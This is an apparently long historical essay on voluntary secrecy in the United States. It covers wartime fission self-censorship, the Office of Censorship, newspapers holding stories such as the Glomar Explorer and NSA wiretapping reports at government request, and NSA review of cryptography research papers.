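The 1939 plan and the second attempt both protected authors' claims to priority and involved the editor of the *Physical Review*. The main difference was that by the second attempt, which worked, most foreign rivals had stopped publishing, so an American who kept quiet was much less likely to lose credit to a group in Paris. Breit also had the standing of the National Academy of Sciences behind him, while Szilard in 1939 had neither a job nor a home. France was also falling, and Ernest Lawrence, who led the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that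 he would have opposed the procedure six months earlier but now felt "essentially on a war basis".

By then the physicists had published several of the basic findings, but not some of the most useful ones.

| Finding | When | Public? | What a reader could learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission releases neutrons | March 1939 | Yes | A chain reaction is conceivable |
| Each fission releases several neutrons | April 1939 | Yes | A chain reaction is likely |
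| Uranium can be turned into neptunium | June 1940 | Yes | The first step towards plutonium |
| Carbon absorbs few neutrons | Spring 1940 | No | A reactor can use carbon |
| A reactor could make a new element that undergoes fission | Spring 1940 | No | One route to a bomb |
| Enough uranium-235, the rare form that splits easily, can be separated for a bomb | Spring 1940, in Britain | No | Another route to a bomb |

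### The Office of Censorship

The United States set up an Office of Censorship in December 1941, within days of the attack on Pearl Harbor. Its director, Byron Price, had been executive news editor of the Associated Press. Censorship of mail and cables crossing the border was compulsory, but domestic news came under a voluntary code, first issued in January 1942. PBS sums up the office's guidance to journalists as asking themselves whether they would want the information if they were the enemy.

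Sweeney's *Secrets of Victory* uses the office's records to explain why journalists complied. The code had no legal penalties, but Price could publicise a violation and expose the offender to ridicule and competitors' anger. The government could also prosecute very damaging disclosures under the Espionage Act, though it considered doing so only once, over the Chicago Tribune's report on the battle of Midway. Radio stations had more to fear because they needed licences. The attorney general told Price that he could take control of them, but Price preferred persuasion.

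Journalists supported the war and knew that compulsory censorship might replace the voluntary code if it failed. They also insisted that the code bind their competitors. The Los Angeles Times threatened to break it in April 1943, after the White House had left the paper off President Roosevelt's train for a second secret tour. Its Washington correspondent telephoned the Office of Censorship to say that the paper would report the trip, and asked what the penalty was. A senior censor replied that if the paper sabotaged the system "we would sock the Times with everything we had." The office had very little power to punish the paper, but the paper backed down.

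Sweeney concludes that no print journalist, and only one radio journalist, deliberately broke the code after learning of it and understanding its purpose. He attributes the thousands of violations that did occur to people who had not received, read or understood the rules. It must have been hard to tell whether an editor was careless or only pretending to be. In one year, the office also counted 78 violations that the army, the navy or other parts of the government had authorised.

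Roosevelt used the code to hide weekend trips, his failing health and his meetings with a former lover, which strained journalists' goodwill. In early 1945 a columnist publicly threatened to break the rule on the president's movements. Price told Roosevelt of an "incipient rebellion" and asked him to disclose more. Roosevelt agreed to announce his returns to Washington, and the protest faded.

Secrecy could also keep people from being warned of danger. At the army's request, Price asked editors in January 1945 not to report the bombs that Japan was sending across the Pacific by balloon. In May one of them killed five children and a pregnant woman in Oregon. The army began a word-of-mouth campaign to warn schools and civic groups, still without press coverage, and wild rumours spread, including one that parts of San Francisco had been destroyed. Price threatened to expose the campaign unless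 the military made a public statement, which it did later that month. Sweeney thinks the press blackout may have contributed to the deaths, but he also credits it with keeping Japan from learning that the balloons were nearly useless.

### The note of June 1943 and the leaks that followed

On 28 June 1943 Price sent editors a confidential note asking them not to mention atom smashing, atomic energy, atomic fission or their equivalents, or the military use of radioactive materials, heavy water and cyclotrons. According to the New York Review of Science Fiction's *Beyond “Deadline”* (2017), the note went to 2,000 daily newspapers, 11,000 weeklies and every radio station in the country. Sending it so widely also revealed to thousands of people that the government considered these subjects sensitive.

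For most topics, if one outlet broke the code, the office might let others carry the same news. It made exceptions for radar and the atomic bomb, so that a single leak would not allow outlets across the country to run the story. The D-Notice system has no such exception.

Local arrangements supplemented the note. Colonel Franklin Matthias ran the site at Hanford, Washington, where the Manhattan Project, the army's bomb programme, made plutonium. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Media Censorship*, he describes asking local newspapers to keep quiet and promising to tell them when the news broke. He kept the promise on the day of the Hiroshima bombing.

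The best-known breach came on 13 March 1944, when the Cleveland Press published "Forbidden City" by John Raper, a columnist who had been on holiday in New Mexico. *The worst of the Manhattan Project leaks* (Wellerstein, 2013) reprints the article in full. Raper named Los Alamos and its scientific director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, and described armed guards and workers who each made only part of a device. He also repeated local reports of huge explosions, as well as guesses about chemical weapons and a beam that stopped aircraft engines. The article never mentioned atoms, so an editor checking it for atomic terms could have missed the danger. Wellerstein argues that it would still have been valuable to a spy because it revealed a large secret laboratory run by a theoretical physicist.

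The military head of Los Alamos blamed local gossip and Oppenheimer's entry in *Who's Who*, and hoped officials could deny the newspaper certain privileges. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, moved to stop further coverage, and the Office of Censorship blocked a related story in Time magazine. Wellerstein, citing the historian Patrick Washburn, says Groves also considered having Raper drafted and sent to the Pacific. He gave up the idea when he learned Raper was in his sixties.

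Other leaks came from officials and from people who did not know there was a secret. The Marshall Foundation (2023) quotes a brigadier general who said that a plant in east Tennessee was secretly making a weapon that might end the war. In 1945, intelligence officers summoned the editor of the University of Chicago's student newspaper after it profiled Arthur Compton, who directed the project's work there. The editor later called their concern preposterous, since anyone could see Fermi and Szilard having lunch in the university dining hall.

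According to the project's internal history, as described in the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”*, investigators examined more than 1,500 cases of loose talk or leakage after September 1943, and officials took corrective action over more than 1,200 violations of procedure. Most of the leaks were inadvertent, and some cases turned out to be harmless. For example, investigators traced several sermons about the energy in uranium-235 to a Bible college's pamphlet.

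### Silence as a signal

Keeping a subject out of print can show that it matters. In 1943 the armed forces tried to stop all publicity about radar, although newspapers had covered it before the war and enemy countries had radar of their own. According to Sweeney, journalists concluded from this effort that radar must be newsworthy.

The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov reasoned similarly about fission. In 1940 he and Konstantin Petrzhak had found that uranium sometimes splits without being hit by a neutron. Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров* recounts that in 1942, as a Red Army lieutenant, he noticed that recent foreign journals no longer carried articles on nuclear topics. He concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on nuclear weapons, and wrote to Stalin urging him to resume research and build a bomb.

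Flyorov could have inferred almost nothing from one missing paper, but a whole field had stopped publishing soon after producing some of the most exciting results in physics. The Americans also did not conceal that they were withholding research. TIME reported the "voluntary censorship" of scientific publications and that the *Physical Review* had begun to appear monthly instead of twice a month.

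Breit's committee only partly explains the silence. Smyth says that few papers reached the committee because most American physicists were busy with war work. Even without censorship, publications would have dropped conspicuously, and Flyorov could have drawn the same conclusion. To hide the drop, the Americans would have needed to keep publishing plausible but harmless fission papers, which would have taken time from physicists they wanted for the project.

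The Soviet bomb programme had other causes besides Flyorov's letter. Another Soviet physicist, Maslov (1941), had already proposed military uses of uranium in February 1941. *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR* based the proposal on recent research, most of it published abroad. According to the Wilson Center's *Pervukhin, Mikhail*, Stalin began a small programme in late 1942 or early 1943, prompted by his own scientists and by intelligence reports about the Anglo-American project. Flyorov's inference was correct, but the Soviet government also had spies who could confirm it.

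### How much the secrecy achieved

The physicists' silence may have mattered most in Germany. Later in 1940 German scientists wrongly concluded from their measurements that carbon absorbed many neutrons. They turned instead to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, and never obtained enough of it. The Columbia figure for carbon, which Fermi had thought it absurd to withhold, could have exposed their mistake. Weart thinks that publishing it might conceivably have changed the course of the war. This is uncertain, because a German reactor would still have been a long way from a bomb.

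The press restrictions are harder to credit with as much. History News Network's *The Time a Cleveland Newspaper Divulged the Manhattan Project* quotes the censorship director's claim that the bomb was the "best-kept single secret of the war", but it also gives Wellerstein's view that the army's work on an atomic super-weapon was something of an open secret in Washington. Some journalists knew and kept quiet, including the columnist Drew Pearson, who learned of the bomb many months before its first test. Germany and Japan seem to have done little with what did leak, and Wellerstein attributes part of the project's secrecy to luck.

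Newspapers and journal editors could not stop espionage. Klaus Fuchs and David Greenglass worked inside the Manhattan Project and passed information to Moscow, which helped the Soviet Union build the bomb it tested in 1949. By keeping the subject out of print, the Americans withheld more from the public, and from governments without well-placed spies, than from the Soviet Union, their main postwar rival.

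After the war, some of the project's scientists argued that there was "no secret to be kept". As Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy* recounts, they opposed keeping nuclear technology a closed field. In the autumn of 1945, nine physicists at the University of Pennsylvania set out to determine how the bomb worked, starting from the government's published report. They wrote a book about it, and the War Department objected.

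## American newspapers that held stories at the government's request

The Office of Censorship closed in 1945, and American officials have had no standing body like the D-Notice committee since. When they want to keep a story out of the news, they usually call the editor or invite the publisher to a meeting. James Risen, who covered intelligence for the New York Times, calls these quiet negotiations an "informal arrangement" in The Intercept's *The Biggest Secret* (2018). He thinks officials for decades avoided pursuing leaks aggressively partly because a crackdown might have ended the arrangement.

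### Why officials ask

A prior restraint is a legal bar on publishing something, imposed before it appears. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court considered a state law that let judges permanently shut down newspapers for printing "malicious, scandalous, and defamatory" material. The Court held, five to four, that the law violated the First Amendment's protection of the press, which binds the states through the Fourteenth. The Court said that rare exceptions were possible, such as stopping a newspaper from printing the sailing dates of troopships in wartime.

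The federal government tested the rule forty years later, in June 1971, when the New York Times began publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of American decisions on Vietnam. The Nixon administration went to court to stop the Times and the Washington Post. The U.S. Supreme Court held that any prior restraint carries a "heavy presumption" against its validity and that the government had not met its "heavy burden" of justifying one. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *New York Times Co. v. United States*, the vote was six to three and the unsigned opinion was three paragraphs long. The opinion did not specify what evidence would have been enough. Two justices in the majority suggested that the government could prosecute a newspaper after publication.

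An American official who asks a judge to stop a story will probably lose, and everyone will learn from the attempt that the story matters. Asking the newspaper privately is less risky. In Britain, by contrast, the Ministry of Defence obtained a court order that kept the Afghan data leak out of the news for almost two years.

### When a request becomes coercion

Editors are free to agree to a request, but the First Amendment limits how officials can pressure them to agree. The leading case, *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), concerned a Rhode Island commission that sent book distributors lists of publications it considered unsuitable for young people. The commission could not ban books, but it reminded distributors in its letters that it could recommend prosecution, and police officers visited distributors to ask what they had done about the lists. The Supreme Court held that this system of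 informal censorship was unconstitutional.

In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Court restated the rule that officials violate the First Amendment if they use the "threat of invoking legal sanctions and other means of coercion" against a third party to suppress speech they disfavour. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Unanimous First Amendment Victory for the NRA (Represented by the ACLU)* reprints the opinion. The NRA, a gun-rights group, alleged that Maria Vullo, the former head of New York's financial regulator, had offered to overlook insurers' unrelated violations if they stopped doing business with the NRA.

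According to SCOTUSblog's *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo*, all nine justices held only that the NRA had "plausibly alleged" that Vullo unlawfully coerced companies she regulated into cutting ties with the group, in order to punish or suppress its advocacy. Because the case was an appeal from a dismissal, the Court had to assume the allegations were true. The Regulatory Review's *A Unanimous Court Sides with the NRA in Free Speech Case* (2024) notes that the NRA would still have to support them with evidence. Officials may still criticise and persuade. To distinguish persuasion from coercion, courts consider the official's wording and tone, whether the official has regulatory power over the listener, whether the listener took the words as a threat, and whether the official mentioned adverse consequences.

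Four weeks later the Court decided *Murthy v. Missouri*, in which two states and five social media users complained that federal officials had pressed platforms to remove posts about Covid-19 and elections. By six votes to three, it held that the plaintiffs lacked standing to seek an injunction because they had not shown a sufficient risk of future injury that was traceable to the officials and that an injunction would prevent. It did not decide whether the officials had coerced anyone. Before the ruling, The Daily Signal's *Guns, Germs, and Speech* had pointed out that the plaintiffs were struggling to show that anyone would censor them in future. The NRA's former insurers, by contrast, were still refusing its business.

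These cases would also govern threats against AI developers, but they leave a gap in enforcement. The company that receives a threat has the best claim, but it may not sue because it wants to stay on good terms with its regulator. Readers who never learn what the company withheld would have trouble getting into court. In the three newspaper stories below, officials seem to have relied mainly on national security arguments, which the First Amendment allows.

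### The Bay of Pigs, 1961

On 7 April 1961, ten days before Cuban exiles trained by the CIA landed at the Bay of Pigs, the New York Times ran a front-page report by Tad Szulc on their preparations. Its editors had removed a reference to the CIA and a statement that the invasion was imminent, and given the story a smaller headline than they first planned.

In the usual account, President Kennedy got the New York Times to tone down its story about the planned Bay of Pigs invasion. The Nation writes that he called the publisher to demand a less prominent and less detailed story, and that the paper yielded. Some versions claim that the Times dropped the story altogether. Kennedy later encouraged the idea that the paper had held back too much. According to WGBH's *The New York Times and the Bay of Pigs* (2016), he told its managing editor, Turner Catledge, that by printing more "you would have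 saved us from a colossal mistake."

W. Joseph Campbell, a historian of journalism, rejects this account in *Puncturing the Times-suppression myth* (2010), treating the paper's supposed surrender to the White House as a legend. His main evidence about the alleged telephone call comes from Harrison Salisbury, a Times journalist who wrote a history of the paper. In a passage Campbell quotes in The Conversation's *60 years after Bay of Pigs, New York Times role and myth*, Salisbury says that Kennedy did not telephone senior Times officials about the story and that the paper edited it "on its own responsibility".

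Campbell also shows that the Times kept reporting. On 9 April it ran another front-page article by Szulc, who wrote that a "liberation army" was in the final stages of training in Central America and Louisiana. Campbell's *NY Times suppression myth makes appearance in freedom of speech* (2015), published on Media Myth Alert, adds that the Miami Herald and the New York Herald Tribune covered the preparations. Kennedy's press secretary later wrote that someone who knew only what the news reported would still have known an enormous amount.

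Campbell argues convincingly that nobody suppressed the story, but his evidence on why the editors trimmed it is weaker. The online biography *Tad Szulc* draws on the journalist David Halberstam's account, in which editors were furious with the publisher, Orvil Dryfoos, over a "much sanitized" article. Dryfoos may have guessed what the government wanted or heard from an official other than Kennedy. But there is no good evidence that Kennedy made a request, so the episode looks more like self-restraint.

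The invasion failed within three days. It would be hard to blame Szulc's article, because The Nation had written about the exiles' training months earlier and the Times had followed with its own report in January. Readers therefore already knew most of what the editors left out, although Kennedy's remark to Catledge implies that the omissions did the damage.

Kennedy did persuade the Times to hold a story in October 1962, when it learned that the Soviet Union had put nuclear missiles in Cuba. The paper held the story for 24 hours, according to *Busting the NYTimes suppression myth, 50 years on* (Campbell, 2011). This request was easier to accept because the danger was plain and Kennedy was about to announce the news himself.

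### The Glomar Explorer, 1975

In August 1974 the CIA tried to raise a Soviet submarine that had sunk in the Pacific six years earlier. It used the Hughes Glomar Explorer, a ship that supposedly belonged to the industrialist Howard Hughes and mined the seabed. Partway up, a large section of the submarine broke off and sank, apparently with the missiles and code equipment that the agency most wanted. *The Glomar Explorer Program and Public Release* (Bennett, 2024) records that President Ford approved a second attempt on 6 February 1975.

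At least two journalists already knew something about the salvage project. Time's *The Press* reports that Seymour Hersh of the New York Times had heard of it in 1973, and that William Colby, the CIA's director, cautioned the paper in early 1974 not to pursue it. In September 1974 Lloyd Shearer of Parade magazine learned about the salvage from a member of the ship's crew. Colby later confirmed the basic facts to him and persuaded him to keep quiet by arguing that the wreck might yield highly secret Soviet coding equipment.

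The Los Angeles Times published the story first. It had learned of it from a police investigation into a burglary at one of Hughes's offices, where a document about the project had gone missing. *Project Azorian* (Aid, Burr and Blanton, 2010) includes White House records showing that Colby called the chief executive of the newspaper's parent company on 7 February but failed to stop the article. It ran on the front page of the next day's first edition and named the wrong ocean as the submarine's location. A CIA official then telephoned the editor, who moved the article to page 18 for later editions.

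Colby now had to stop other news organisations from following it up. The D.C. Circuit (1981), a federal appeals court that later heard a case about his efforts, wrote that he took encouragement from the Chicago Tribune's report on Midway, which Japan had failed to act on. He called or visited editors, briefed them on the project, and asked them in return not to publish unless someone else did. The court listed eleven organisations that agreed:

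- The New York Times, Los Angeles Times, Washington Post and Washington Star
- The three main commercial television networks and a public broadcaster
- Time, Newsweek and Parade

This bargain removed much of the commercial reason to publish first. An editor who kept quiet received an authoritative briefing and could still run the story as soon as a competitor did. The Harvard Crimson's *It's All in the Family* complained that Colby boasted to each organisation about the others he had "locked up". His boast would have reassured an editor worried about losing the story. But under the same terms, a single editor's refusal would free all the others to publish.

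Colby said he wanted the story held because publicity would prevent the second attempt. The New York Times agreed to wait until the CIA had made or abandoned that attempt, according to Hersh (1975) in *C.I.A. Ship Brought Up Part of Soviet Sub Lost in 1968*, but it reserved the right to publish if others were about to. At least four well-informed sources told Hersh that the Los Angeles Times article had already removed the original justification for silence, and intelligence officials assumed that the Soviet Union had seen the article. But Time's *ESPIONAGE* reported that the CIA insisted the Soviets had missed it, in which case Colby still had a secret to protect.

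On 18 March 1975 the columnist Jack Anderson described the operation on his national radio programme, despite Colby's pleas. He said that a lawyer was about to reveal it anyway. The New York Times had Hersh's article ready and printed it the next morning, which prompted the Los Angeles Times to publish too. By then the wider press had kept quiet for 38 days after the first report, and the New York Times had held back, on and off, for more than a year.

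Unredacted (2012) describes a meeting on 19 March at which Ford's defence secretary, James Schlesinger, wanted to confirm the story because the salvage was a major American accomplishment. Colby objected that confirmation would pressure Moscow to respond. He recalled that a summit had collapsed in 1960 after President Eisenhower acknowledged spy flights over the Soviet Union. Ford took Colby's advice and the administration said nothing.

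The harm Colby predicted largely happened. According to the CIA's *The Exposing of Project AZORIAN*, by late June the Soviets knew about the mission and had sent a ship to guard the site, and the White House cancelled the second attempt. It is less clear how much the United States lost. Aid and colleagues describe a 1998 book, *Blind Man's Bluff*, which claims the CIA did not try again because the missing section had disintegrated on the seabed. That fits poorly with Ford's approval of a second mission in February, but the CIA has never released the records that would settle the question.

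Publication also helped the CIA, which Congress was investigating for spying on Americans and plotting assassinations. Bennett argues that the salvage gave the agency's supporters an example of legitimate and ingenious intelligence work. Shearer suspected that the CIA had wanted the story published all along. Even the appeals court thought the submarine story might be a fallback cover for some other mission, and that Colby might have tried to suppress it to make it more believable.

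The journalist Harriet Ann Phillippi asked for the CIA's records of its approaches to the press. The agency replied that it could neither confirm nor deny that any existed, an answer now known as a "Glomar response". It dropped that position after she sued, and in 1977 it released 16 documents in full and 134 in part. The court let the CIA withhold the rest, but Colby's campaign is still unusually well documented because of the papers it released.

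### The wiretapping story, 2004–2005

The New York Times seems to have been the only newspaper with the next story, and it held it for much longer. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush authorised the National Security Agency to eavesdrop without warrants on some communications of people in the United States. HuffPost reports that Thomas Tamm, a Justice Department lawyer, contacted the Times reporter Eric Lichtblau in the spring of 2004. Lichtblau and Risen worked on the story for several months and, according to The New York Review of Books, apparently submitted a draft in October, shortly before the presidential election.

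Senior administration officials asked the paper not to publish. They argued that the article could jeopardise investigations and alert would-be terrorists that they might be under scrutiny, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Critics Question Timing of Surveillance Story*. Bill Keller, the executive editor, decided to hold the story. Risen, Lichtblau and Washington bureau editor Rebecca Corbett disagreed, and Lichtblau later said the administration had "pretty actively misled" Keller.

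Important sources wanted the story published before the election and threatened to take it to another newspaper. In the Glomar case, editors had promised to hold the story only as long as no competitor was about to publish it. Here, however, the threat made Keller more cautious. He told Washingtonian (2012) that the sources "wanted to hurt Bush" and that their political motive had alarmed him. The sources do not appear to have carried out the threat, and no competitor published first.

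Risen eventually became the paper's competitor. He had described the eavesdropping programme in a book, *State of War*, which his publisher planned to release in mid-January 2006, and he showed Lichtblau the chapter in the autumn of 2005. If the book came out first, readers would learn about the eavesdropping and that the Times had known and kept quiet. The paper and the White House resumed discussions, and on 5 December the newspaper's publisher, Arthur Sulzberger, listened to the administration's objections in the Oval Office. The Times published the story on 16 December, after what Lichtblau counts as "13 long months" of silence.

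Keller gave a different reason for the change, saying that further reporting had uncovered more misgivings inside the government about the surveillance and had convinced editors that they could describe it without exposing methods that were not already public. But The Seattle Times' *Timing, book raise questions* (2005) noted that neither the article nor Keller's statement mentioned the book. FAIR, a media watchdog critical of The New York Times, quotes an unnamed reporter at the paper who told the Los Angeles Times that editors agreed to publish once they realised the story would appear in the book anyway.

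Both explanations could be partly true. New reporting may have made Keller more comfortable with the story, but it does not explain why the paper published a month before the book's release. In its first statements, the paper said it had held the story for a year but did not mention that the internal debate had begun before the election. A reader could therefore miss that voters might have known about the programme in November 2004 if the story had run earlier.

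There seems to be no public evidence that the article helped a terrorist or ruined an investigation, but the government could have kept such evidence secret. The Times also left out some details, so the published story may have done less harm than the draft that officials saw in 2004 would have. Bush confirmed the programme's existence the day after publication, whereas Ford had stayed silent about the submarine.

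### The editors' defence and later regrets

Editors who held these stories generally defended their right to judge each case. A. M. Rosenthal, managing editor of the New York Times in 1975, said the benefits of publishing the Glomar story at once did not outweigh the problem of disclosing a continuing military operation. Ben Bradlee of the Washington Post described weighing a government's claim that a story would harm national security against "the conviction that you're being conned." Time, which had also agreed to wait, thought the editors had been right.

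George Reedy, a former White House press secretary, answered that newspapers should not decide what is in the national interest. If every paper did so, he said, readers would soon have only government propaganda. Tom Wicker, a columnist at the New York Times, found it hard to see why so many organisations thought the submarine story worth withholding. Even Anderson acknowledged having withheld other stories for the CIA.

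Reedy's rule would have required the Times to publish news of the Cuban missiles a day early, whatever the risk. The editors' approach has a different weakness because they often had to rely on the officials making the request to tell them how much harm a story would do. In the wiretapping case, Keller's own staff thought those officials had misled him.

Some people at the Times came to regret its restraint. Clifton Daniel, a later managing editor, argued in 1966 that Kennedy might have cancelled the Bay of Pigs invasion if newspapers had reported it more diligently. Corbett recalled "a certain angst" over the wiretapping decision. About a year before the September 2001 attacks, Risen learned that CIA officers had gone to Afghanistan to seek a rebel leader's help against Osama bin Laden. George Tenet, then the CIA director, told him that publication would endanger the officers, and Risen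 agreed to wait. He later wondered whether a public debate might have made the government take bin Laden more seriously.

Risen became less willing to hold stories. His book also described a botched CIA operation that the Times had kept out of the paper at the government's request. Prosecutors spent years trying to make him identify his sources for that chapter, and by 2014 he had run out of appeals and faced possible jail. The government had not stopped the book, but it could still prosecute the sources.

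Holding a story did not always keep the secret operation going. In late 2002 Risen learned that the CIA had a prison in Thailand for al-Qaeda detainees, and officials persuaded the Times not to report it. A Senate committee found in 2014 that the CIA closed the prison partly because the newspaper knew about it.

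## Voluntary review of research papers: cryptography and bird flu

In the early 1980s American cryptographers began sending research papers to the National Security Agency (NSA), which could ask them to change a paper or not to publish it. In late 2011 a US advisory board asked two groups of virologists to leave the methods out of their papers on bird flu. None of these requests were legally binding. American physicists had reviewed one another's fission papers in 1940 because of the war, but these requests came from government bodies in peacetime.

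### What the NSA feared

The NSA intercepts and deciphers foreign communications and protects the US government's own. Until the 1970s, the most advanced American work on codes was classified. Then researchers at Stanford and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) developed public-key cryptography. In older systems, two people had to share a secret key before exchanging messages. In a public-key system, each person publishes one key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message to them, and keeps secret a second key that decrypts it. Two strangers can therefore communicate securely. The best-known version is RSA, named after its inventors at MIT, Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman.

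*Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) describes three dangers that worried the US government. Foreign governments might adopt codes that the NSA could not easily break. They might learn from a paper that their codes were weak, and replace them. They might also learn something that helped them break American codes, which stay in use for decades. In 1982 the United States still had encoding equipment from soon after the Second World War, and the NSA was working on systems meant to last until 2030.

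These fears were hard to explain in public. If a paper exposed a weakness in a foreign code, the NSA could not say so without hinting at whose messages it was reading. Secrecy could also harm national security. Wallerstein pointed out that American businesses increasingly relied on electronic communications, and that without good encryption, foreign agents might be able to manipulate their data.

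### Warnings and secrecy orders

In 1977 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional society, planned a symposium that included several papers on cryptography. Joseph Meyer, an IEEE member, wrote to warn that the speakers could be prosecuted under arms export law. The law covered technical data about codes as well as code machines, and a talk might count as an export because foreigners would be in the audience. Meyer gave only his home address, but he turned out to work for the NSA.

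The warning worked for a time. The MIT scientists stopped distributing their RSA paper while lawyers reviewed the matter, according to a history of the dispute from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM, 1994). *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* (Pierce, 1984) reports that Stanford's lawyers told a graduate student the university would defend a professor but might not pay to defend him, so his adviser presented the paper in his place. Pierce gives the maximum prison term as two years, but Martin Hellman, the Stanford professor who helped invent public-key cryptography, remembered it as "something like five years in jail" in SciLogs' *The Professor vs. the NSA*.

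The symposium went ahead and the government took no action. The NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Ray Inman, denied that the agency had tried to suppress academic work, and cited a Senate committee's finding that Meyer had acted on his own. If that is right, one employee writing from home briefly stopped the circulation of one of the field's most important papers.

The NSA was officially involved in the next dispute. In October 1977 the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device invented by one of its professors, George Davida. Six months later, at the NSA's request, the Patent Office ordered Davida to keep the device secret or risk a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. The office did not explain the order or say how long it would last.

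Davida and the university's chancellor protested publicly, and the government withdrew the order in June 1978. Howard Bremer handled a patent application from the same university that was almost certainly Davida's. He says in *Letter from Howard W. Bremer to Reagan Scurlock* (1978) that formal ways to challenge such orders existed but nobody used them. He apparently credits the withdrawal to the university administration's efforts.

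Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler. An internal NSA history, quoted in a reader comment on Schneier on Security's *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021), records that Inman had decided to "err on the side of national security". After press coverage and letters from a senator, the government lifted the order in October 1978. According to Reason's *Data Privacy*, the NSA explained that the danger was less severe than it had first thought.

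Secrecy orders had the force of law, but they applied only to inventions in patent applications. To stop an ordinary research paper, the NSA would have had to rely on the export rules that Meyer had cited. In May 1978 the Justice Department advised the White House that those rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint when applied to the ideas of private scientists. The advice was not binding, but it made prosecution much riskier for the government.

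### Inman's appeal and the study group

In a public speech in 1979, Inman said that open publication of cryptographic research was harming national security, and that the NSA would ask Congress for power to limit it unless the two sides found another solution. At his request, the American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel.

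The NSA wanted a law that would make it a crime to publish certain cryptographic work without its permission. The group rejected compulsory review, partly because its members had no security clearance and could not judge how much secrecy was necessary. They also thought researchers were more likely to cooperate with a voluntary system. In 1981 they proposed one for a two-year trial:

1. The NSA would consult the technical societies about which research areas to cover, and invite authors in those areas to send in their manuscripts.
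2. An author would send the paper to the NSA and a journal at the same time.
3. The NSA would return it promptly with any requests for changes, deletions or delay, and would explain them as far as it could.
4. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two of them appointed by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser.
5. The author and the journal could then publish whatever the outcome.

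Davida was the only member of the group to dissent. He argued that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to real code systems. He also feared that voluntary review would lead to compulsory review, and that the NSA would use the group's report to argue for government controls.

The NSA already had some influence over researchers through their funding. In 1975 it claimed that only it could fund cryptographic research, but lawyers at the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main funder of basic science, found no basis for this. The NSF still agreed in 1977 to send grant proposals to the NSA for comment. In 1980 Inman objected to proposals from Adleman and Rivest, saying that publishing the likely results would damage national security, and suggested that they seek NSA money instead. Adleman feared that if the NSA funded his work, it would classify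 it.

The NSF funded both Adleman and Rivest anyway, but it required Adleman to submit results that might need classification and wait up to sixty days before publishing them. MIT objected to the same condition for Rivest and negotiated different wording. MIT said the condition was unnecessary because it already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA whenever it sent them to other experts for comment.

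### What the reviews changed

When Wallerstein wrote in 1982, the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers. It thought two of them affected national security, and it reached an agreement with the authors in both cases. Two years later, Pierce called the system a failure, citing a 1982 book that said researchers had "all but officially ignored" it. That seems too strong. The few dozen people in the field published fewer than 100 papers a year, so 46 was a substantial number. But some researchers refused to take part, and the NSA could not tell what it was missing.

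The NSA was also dissatisfied. It most feared a "blockbuster" paper, a breakthrough that nobody submitted for review. It also disliked authors sending papers to journals and to the agency at the same time. But simultaneous submission probably helped the system survive, because review did not delay publication unless the NSA found a problem.

In 1989 an NSA spokeswoman said that the agency approved about 93% of the papers it received. ACM found that the two-year trial was still running in 1994, about a decade after it should have ended. Some authors had withheld papers at the NSA's request and others had made what ACM called "minor" changes, but the NSA made few requests and researchers did not feel imposed upon. The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) also found no long-term chilling effect, though it based this on ACM's history. Neither source counts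 the people who avoided the field or turned down grants. Pierce mentions one scientist who refused NSF money because he feared NSA control.

Davida's fear that review would become compulsory was reasonable. Pierce reports that the NSA responded to poor cooperation by threatening to enforce restrictive laws. In August 1982 officials threatened export penalties to get more than 100 unclassified papers removed from an optical engineering symposium. But review of cryptography papers was still voluntary in 1994.

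### The Merkle paper

Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist at Xerox, wrote a paper in 1989 on encryption that ran quickly in ordinary software. At the time, most systems needed special hardware to run at a useful speed. Xerox showed the paper to the government while seeking a licence to export a program. *Paper on Codes Is Sent Despite U.S. Objections* (Markoff, 1989) reports that, according to Xerox executives, NSA officials said they preferred that the paper not be published. The NSA said it had no record of reviewing the paper.

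Xerox decided not to publish. But Merkle had already given copies to colleagues for comment, and one of them passed the paper to John Gilmore, an independent computer consultant. On 13 July 1989 Gilmore posted it on Usenet, a network of discussion groups that reached more than 8,000 sites worldwide. He also offered printed copies for $10.

Gilmore gave his reasons in *Merkle's "A Software Encryption Function" now published and available* (1989). He had heard that the NSA had threatened to stop buying from Xerox if the company published the paper. A Xerox vice president denied that pressure from the agency had played any part and said that not publishing was a business decision. Xerox acknowledged a request, but the only evidence of a threat is Gilmore's secondhand account.

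Gilmore had no contracts with the NSA to lose. He had also read the export rules, which exempted information that was already published and available to anyone. He argued that once he published the paper, people could legally send it abroad. Markoff reported that Gilmore could not face criminal charges, and Xerox did not sue. Merkle told the sites that had received the paper that he disagreed with Gilmore's decision to publish it.

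### Commercial and foreign cryptography

The Merkle case was an early sign that companies wanted cryptography for their own products and customers. Pierce cites an estimate that American banks were moving about $400 billion a day by computer in the early 1980s. In 1977 the government approved the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher developed by IBM with changes from the NSA, and by 1986 the NSA had certified more than 400 products that used it. A company founded to sell RSA listed Apple, IBM and Microsoft among its customers by 1991. Companies whose business depended on encryption had much more to lose by keeping quiet than a professor whose paper was published a few months late.

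Foreign researchers had no reason to send their work to the NSA. By 1994, researchers in Israel and Japan had published the first attacks on DES that threatened to be faster than trying every possible key. The German mathematician Claus Schnorr held patents on a digital signature method similar to one that an NSA employee later tried to patent. Even if every American had accepted the agency's advice, readers abroad could still have learned a great deal about codes.

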